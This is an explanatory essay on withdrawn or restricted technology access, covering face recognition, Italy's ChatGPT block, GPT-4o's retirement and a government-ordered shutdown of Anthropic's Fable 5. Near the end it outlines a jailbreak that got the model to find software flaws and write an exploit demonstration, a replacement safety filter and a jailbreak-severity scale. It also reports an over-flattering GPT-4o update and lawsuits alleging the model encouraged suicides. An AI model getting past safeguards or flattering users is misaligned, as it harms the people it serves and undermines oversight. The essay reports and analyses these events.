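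Some customers are trying to become less dependent. Germany's interior ministry has bought exclusive use of satellite capacity from Planet, with a data platform in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026). Other customers cannot buy up this capacity, but the supplier is still American-owned. The non-profit Common Space wants to launch a satellite from a country outside American control to serve journalists and aid workers, but it still has to raise the money.

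The House Intelligence Committee wants more government control and has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places, which was also the reasoning behind the 2020 rules.

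## Face recognition, withdrawn from the public and kept by police

When Planet Labs withheld its images of the Gulf in 2026, the US government still had its own satellites. The public and the state also have unequal access to face recognition. Clearview AI, an American company, can sell police a search that identifies a stranger from a photograph, but a court order bars it from selling that search to most businesses and private individuals.

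### How a face search works

To search for a face, a user uploads a photograph, and software converts the face in it into a list of numbers called a template. Apple's Photos app uses 128 numbers per face, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). Developers train the software on many pictures until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people do not. The search compares the new template with every template in a database and returns the closest ones. PimEyes, a search site open to anyone, returns results in a few seconds, with links to the pages where the photographs appeared. Those pages are likely to reveal names, home towns and employers, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026).

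A match means only that two faces are similar. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. It would hardly ever do so at a passport gate, where it compares each traveller with one photograph. A search through a billion templates would return about 1,000 wrong people, whether or not the right one was in the database. The operator can require a closer match, but will then miss more correct matches.

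Free software can turn a face into a template, but collecting billions of photographs and recording where each came from is much harder. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts the scale of this business at 60 billion faces. A company with such a database keeps it on its own servers and can refuse any customer, so it controls access through the database. The photographs matter more than the templates, because anyone who still has them can recompute the templates.

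### The suppliers that withdrew

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. Over four days in June, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition.

IBM acted first, telling Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software and opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). It continued to support existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Because its statement covered only general-purpose software, IBM could also still do custom work. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British Home Office for a system to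 match biometric data, including faces.

Amazon suspended police use of its product Rekognition for a year, saying in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims kept their access. Congress passed no such rules that year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension without giving a reason, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons, a use that a ban on comparing faces may not cover.

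Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until the country had a law "grounded in human rights". It had no police customers there at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so it gave up no existing business. When an interviewer asked about federal agencies, its president, Brad Smith, promised only to avoid uses that led to bias against women and minorities, FedScoop reported. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring all customers to apply for approval before using its face identification service. Strictly speaking, that ended public access to the service, although the original promise covered only police.

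Smith also warned that if every responsible company left the market, it would belong to companies that were "not prepared to take a stand" (Prothom Alo, *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*). This has largely happened. The US immigration enforcement agency spends money on Clearview (Cushing and Masnick, *Clearview stories*). The Bureau of Indian Affairs, another federal agency, was using Clearview months before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person cases (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). The promises of 2020 probably changed which companies supplied the police more than what the police could do.

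### Meta's shutdown and return

Facebook used to recognise people in its users' photographs and suggest their names. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would end this and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that the company cited growing concern about the technology and its misuse by governments, police and others.

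Facebook may also have had less principled reasons for withdrawing face recognition. Bernoff observed in *Facebook is purging face recognition. Here's why I don't trust it* that leaked documents had just embarrassed the company and that it needed good publicity. That February, a judge had also approved its $650 million settlement of a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. In 2024 the company paid Texas another $1.4 billion, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024).

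Most users could still tag their friends by hand. Blind users lost more, because the system had helped tell them who was in a picture. Meta kept its recognition algorithm and did not rule out using it in future products, Computer Weekly reported at the time.

Meta started to bring back face recognition in October 2024, when it began testing the technology to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover stolen accounts. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) records that the company extended both uses to Britain, the European Union and South Korea in March 2025, after talks with regulators.

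A company that withdraws a product voluntarily can also bring it back when it likes. In June 2026 Wired found unreleased face recognition software in Meta's camera glasses app, which was on 50 million phones. Meta removed the software a day later but denied that Wired's article was the reason (Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The following month Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was considering glasses that would name people the wearer already knew. He said this was blind users' most frequent request and did not require a central database of faces (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

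### Clearview and the Illinois law

Clearview could not reverse its withdrawal so easily, because it had agreed to a court order. The order arose under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get people's written consent before collecting measurements of their faces. People whose data a company takes without consent can sue for a fixed sum without proving financial loss. Each person's claim is small, but a lawyer can combine millions of them, so the Act eases the free-rider problem that Olson described.

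Clearview copied photographs from across the web and at first let private customers as well as police search them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued it in May 2020. The groups included organisations representing victims of sexual exploitation, sex workers and Latina women, some of whom had good reason to fear that a stalker would find them. The people who organised in this dispute were therefore those the technology could identify, whereas in the other cases so far they were mostly users.

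Clearview's defences included the First Amendment, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. Free speech had helped Daniel Bernstein challenge the export rules on encryption code, but Clearview used it to defend a database against people who claimed a right to privacy. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, but the two sides settled before any court decided which right should prevail.

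The settlement took effect when the court signed ACLU's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) that May. ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, paid or free, unless it meets the Act's consent rules or qualifies for an exemption under the Act. Government employees may not use the database for private purposes. Illinois agencies, including the police, lost access for five years, but federal agencies and those of every other state could still buy it.

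Clearview also agreed to delete the templates it had made while serving private customers. But the agreement allowed it to recreate them for government work, and the parties acknowledged that it might already have done so. Deleting the templates therefore had little effect on police searches.

Clearview had already stopped selling to private customers, so the settlement's private ban only made that decision binding. The ACLU could not easily have won a similar ban on sales to police, because the Act exempts contractors working for state and local government. The difference between police and public access came largely from this exemption, which legislators wrote years before anyone could search billions of faces. No legislature had compared police with private users and decided that only police should have the technology.

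### City bans and the European ban

Several American cities instead restricted the police. San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston followed in 2020. Residents of both cities could still use sites like PimEyes. Portland, Oregon, also barred businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

Some of these bans did not last. New Orleans adopted one in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022 so that police could investigate violent crime. Virginia restricted local police in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later. Where bans remained, officers sometimes evaded them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces, which the bans did not cover, to run searches for them.

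The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security cameras.

| Measure | Police | Private users |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview settlement | Illinois agencies barred until May 2027, others free to buy | Most barred from Clearview permanently |
| San Francisco's ban | City police barred | Not affected |
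| EU AI Act | No new databases from untargeted scraping | No new databases from untargeted scraping |

The European ban has the broadest wording and has applied since 2 February 2025. But each country had to appoint an authority to enforce it, and Germany did so only in the summer of 2026. By October, that authority had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not tell Köver whether it was investigating.

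The German government was meanwhile preparing laws to let its own authorities match faces against images on the internet. AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected that this would create the technical means to track everyone in public. European privacy rights do sometimes restrain the state, however. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person as a result. The country's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

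European regulators have also had trouble with Clearview. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. One question is whether work for foreign governments puts a private company outside British privacy law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If it does, working for governments would protect Clearview abroad much as it does in Illinois. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

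### Why PimEyes survived

PimEyes still sells face searches to the public, which Clearview is not allowed to do. In Germany, €32.90 a month buys up to 75 searches a day, or less than two cents each for someone who uses them all. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* presents the service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and protect their privacy. Some customers surely use it for that, for instance to find intimate photographs posted without their consent, but a user can just as easily upload a picture of someone else.

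PimEyes has survived mainly because no regulator has seriously tried to act against it. Over five years it claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and it now appears to be in Dubai. *No action taken against PimEyes*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes a complaint that Matthias Marx, a German computer security researcher, made to the Hamburg data protection authority in July 2020. The authority considered the service unlawful but only sent the company a letter. It closed the case in November 2025, saying it could not have enforced anything stronger, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026).

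Marx sued the authority in April 2026. His supporters argue that it could have frozen the company's money in Europe, ordered its service providers to delete data or acted against its Georgian managing director. Pressure at these further control points might work. Clearview was easier to pressure because it wanted American government contracts and had lawyers who came to court. PimEyes depends on thousands of small subscriptions and seems to have little to gain from cooperating. Even if it closed, other face search sites could take its customers. Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK* already described a growing number of them in 2022.

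### Whether police should keep what the public lost

The best argument for the arrangement is that police and stalkers use the same search for very different purposes. A police force can log its searches for a court to examine later, whereas nobody supervises a private user at home. Defenders of government-approved access to frontier models make a similar argument about vetted users. The benefits can also be great. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation involving the company located 34 missing children and teenagers. A press release can't establish how many of them investigators would have found anyway, but even a few additional rescues would matter a great deal.

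Police can do more damage with a false match than a private user, who may harass a stranger but can't jail one. ACLU (2021) pointed to several Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after false matches. Governments can also use face searches to identify protesters, which few private users have the power or motive to do on a large scale.

The public also loses a means of investigation. In 2023 the journalist Michael Colborne used PimEyes to find recent photographs of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of a militant group. German police had been seeking her for decades, and arrested her in Berlin the following February. Supporters of police face searches cited the case as a reason to give officers the same tool, but it supports giving journalists access at least as strongly.

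Police access is easiest to defend when it is limited to serious crimes and missing people, every search is recorded, and any arrest requires independent evidence. The Clearview settlement requires none of this. It bars sales to Illinois police until May 2027 and expressly places no other limits on the company's government work. Its bar on sales to most private customers has no end date.

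## ChatGPT in Italy and the retirement of GPT-4o

Unlike PimEyes, OpenAI, ChatGPT's American developer, cooperated with European privacy authorities. It wanted to keep its European users, so it responded quickly when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, intervened in 2023. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. In 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for its own reasons, but protests led it to restore the model for six months. Neither withdrawal was related to national security.

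### The order of March 2023

ChatGPT was less than four months old when a data breach on 20 March 2023 exposed users' personal data and chats. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

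The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the Garante investigated, but it did not forbid Italians to use ChatGPT. A hosted chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI complied by blocking Italy. It could do this quickly because an IP address shows roughly where someone is. To block only foreigners in 2026, Anthropic would have needed to know its users' citizenship, which an IP address does not reveal.

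OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its senior managers did so by video two days later. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended:

- It had to explain on its website how it used people's data for training, and show users this notice when they registered or returned.
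- People in Italy needed a way to object to the use of their data, and to have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.
- OpenAI could no longer justify training on users' chats as part of its contract with them. It had to rely either on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest", and in the second case let them opt out.
- Italian users had to state their age before entering, so that the site could turn away minors.

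The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and propose a proper system of age checks by the end of May.

These demands were modest. None required OpenAI to retrain its model, and a child could get past the first age check by lying. On 28 April OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was available in Italy again (Chan, 2023). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's changes included a form that let all European users keep their chats out of the training data. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that some of the new information also reached users outside Europe. Italy's order therefore changed the service for people in many other countries.

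Italian software developers complained online about losing a tool they used every day. There is little sign that their complaints influenced the Garante, whose April decision refers only to its dealings with OpenAI. Access returned because the company wanted to meet the conditions and could do so cheaply.

### How Italians managed without ChatGPT

The sudden block let economists compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had ChatGPT. Several economists studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each user does and when.

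Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers. They reported that software releases by Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Only about 2 per cent of users made a release on a given day, and broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant fall.

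The next version no longer reported this finding. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the block, and found no significant effect on overall output in Italy. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise.

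Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. During the block, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 per cent, with the largest drop among beginners, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent.

The longer study is better evidence about losing ChatGPT for a month, since four days is very short for software work. But its estimate of a 6.4 per cent loss in output seems high. Neither study had data on who used ChatGPT, so that figure is an average that includes people who never did. If a third of the programmers used it, those users would have lost an average of about 19 per cent of their output, which is a lot for a new product they could still reach by other means.

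Many Italians looked for other ways to reach ChatGPT. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day after the block and fell back over the next three. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9 per cent higher that week. Employers often forbid such tools on office computers, so people probably found it easier to get round the block at home than at work. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available.

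Financial analysts seem to have had more trouble. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign ones who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italians used AI less and published fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign that investors had poorer information. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9 per cent worse than shares in less exposed ones. That effect seems too large for a temporary block on a four-month-old chatbot, and the published abstract omits the figure.

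### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the data breach and training its models without an established legal basis, and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on the condition that the company supply a guarantee for the full amount.

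A year later the court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's emergency order, and the Irish authority recognised it in February 2024. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have passed it to Ireland in February. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that the Irish authority can still take up the accusations, and that national authorities can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection.

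The emergency order achieved more than the fine. It took effect at once and kept OpenAI out of the Italian market while it was in force, so the company changed its service within a month. The fine took 19 months to impose, and OpenAI has not had to pay it. This gives regulators a reason to threaten access even when their complaint is about something else. The 2023 order was meant to protect people's data, but users lost ChatGPT because blocking them was the fastest way for OpenAI to comply.

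### The order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. According to Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply completely insufficient. The same day, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Unlike the temporary order against OpenAI, this one was "definitive".

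The Garante made similar complaints in both cases, which differed mainly in how the companies responded. OpenAI accepted the Garante's authority and negotiated a list of conditions, while DeepSeek rejected that authority, which left nothing to negotiate. The order against DeepSeek covered only the company's own service. D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that the model itself is open source, so Italians could still run it on their own computers or use it through another host.

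### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year it was the model most people used by default in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that would automatically adjust how long it spent on each question.

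GPT-5 was the better model by OpenAI's measures, and many people gained from the change. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the daily share of free users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. But thousands of users protested, many of them on Reddit, where Altman was answering questions the day after the change. He promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and within a week all paying users had it back, though free users did not. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake, and promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement.

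In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others were attached to it as a companion and found its replacement cold. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned these separate complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Pierson's account of dependence fits the first group well, since they had learned how GPT-4o responded and would have to start again. For the second group, a more capable model did not replace the companion they had lost.

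OpenAI also had reasons to be wary of the warmth these users valued. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. Later that year several families sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives' suicides. In September OpenAI began passing some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, even when a subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers complained that they were no longer getting the model they had paid to keep.

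### The final retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It added that protesters' comments had shaped the newer models, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were.

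The usage figure of 0.1 per cent understates the demand. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI seems to have counted them in the total. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 per cent could mean several hundred thousand people. Still, a company would not normally maintain a separate product for 2 per cent of its subscribers, and OpenAI had said in August that it would watch usage when deciding how long to keep the model.

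The protest gave paying users six more months of GPT-4o, two weeks' notice and some influence over the style of later models. They did not get a lasting right to the model or a copy they could run themselves, though some had asked OpenAI to publish the weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available to software developers through its programming interface. Other users could reach it that way too, but they would have to pay for each use and rebuild the familiar chat service around it.

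The campaigners were a small group with a lot at stake, which made them easy to mobilise. OpenAI gave way within a day when their anger threatened the launch of its most important product. By February most subscribers had moved to newer models, and those who remained could threaten little except to cancel their subscriptions. No law required OpenAI to keep selling the model.

### Price, usage limits and scarce computing power

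A provider can also restrict access to a model without withdrawing it. Every answer from a hosted model takes up time on expensive chips, so a company with more demand than its chips can meet has to ration their use. It can raise the price, limit the number of messages or switch people to a smaller model once they reach a limit. Some people can then no longer afford to use the model as much as they did before.

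In early 2026, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's main model, before the service moved them to a smaller one. Plus subscribers could send 160 every three hours, more than 25 times the hourly rate. The Pro plan, with far higher limits, cost $200 a month. Free users therefore had access to GPT-5.2 but could not work with it all day, as paying subscribers could.

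Companies can also tighten limits for people who already pay. In March 2026 Anthropic made Claude subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster during the busiest hours of the working week, because demand was growing. It estimated that about 7 per cent of users would reach limits they had not reached before. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover use through outside programs such as OpenClaw, which can keep a model working for hours without a person typing. Subscribers then had to pay extra to use Claude in these programs.

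Rationing of this kind may be fairer than letting the heaviest users slow the service for everyone, and a company can reverse it when new chips arrive. But it is harder for users to oppose than the removal of GPT-4o. They reach their limits at different times, and many never reach them, so they don't all lose the same thing at once. Someone who runs out of messages is more likely to wait, pay more or try a competitor than to join a campaign.

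## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. The public regained access to Fable about 18 days later, with a stricter filter.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Like the earlier Mythos Preview, it went only to selected organisations, which use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

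### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to two people who spoke to Fortune (2026).

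The two sides describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Both accounts could be accurate, and they leave open whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem first.

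At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality at such short notice, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available. R Street, a think tank, points out that people don't state their nationality when they open an account, and that the order would not have stopped Americans from passing the models' answers on to foreigners.

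On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed closed until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide on 1 July. The government had therefore reopened the more dangerous version first, for users it had approved. Subscribers could use Fable within their normal plans until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits.

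### Reported motives

The Amazon report exists, since Anthropic reviewed it and worked with Amazon on a remedy, but how much it influenced the decision is less certain. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

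The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives had also warned the administration. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that concerns about unauthorised Chinese access were another reason. Such concerns would fit the order's legal basis better than the jailbreak does, because Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter did not specify what those services might do with the models.

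Many people suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that allowed "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Fortune reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, denied any connection between the order and the dispute.

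The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found them illegal and concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

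Lin's ruling makes the revenge theory more plausible, but it concerned a different department. The Commerce Department also lifted its order within three weeks, which would be odd if it wanted revenge. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to approved users first, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. On 13 June Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had written on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read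 and repair a particular body of code, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

Anthropic then tested weaker models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable had found. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, by far the least capable, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were designed to support defensive work (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Security teams often write such demonstrations to understand a flaw before they repair it.

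Anthropic had an obvious stake in these results, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check them. They are good evidence that Fable's answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the safeguards. The government could reasonably worry that someone who got past a filter for an easy task might also get past it for a task that only Fable and Mythos could do.

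Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards into that margin but were still far from obtaining anything dangerous. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, without finding one. Anthropic also said that somebody probably would eventually, and that no company could make a model completely resistant. The dispute was therefore largely about how serious a weakness in the safeguards should be before a government withdraws a product. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

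While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks each exchange and blocks suspicious requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. That figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging, which makes the model slightly less useful than it was before the withdrawal. Users had already complained that Fable refused too much, and Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the new filter refuses.

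According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so if Anthropic has summarised its view fairly, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had judged inadequate. The two judgements are compatible, because even the best available safeguards may not be good enough for a model this capable.

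### A scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

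| What the scale measures | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

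A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero, so the scale would have settled the June dispute in the company's favour. Comparing a model with existing tools is sensible, because withholding what people can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. But the standard becomes more lenient with every release, so a jailbreak that would have caused alarm one year could count as harmless the next because competitors had published equally capable models.

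### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government's legal theory had four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. One section allows temporary controls on emerging technologies.
2. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. The regulation that Lutnick cited allows this where there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get hold of something.
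3. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
4. Letting a foreigner use Fable or Mythos over the internet counts as giving that person the model.

The first three steps are familiar. BIS has sent many such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world. The regulation he cited applies to only a short list of countries.

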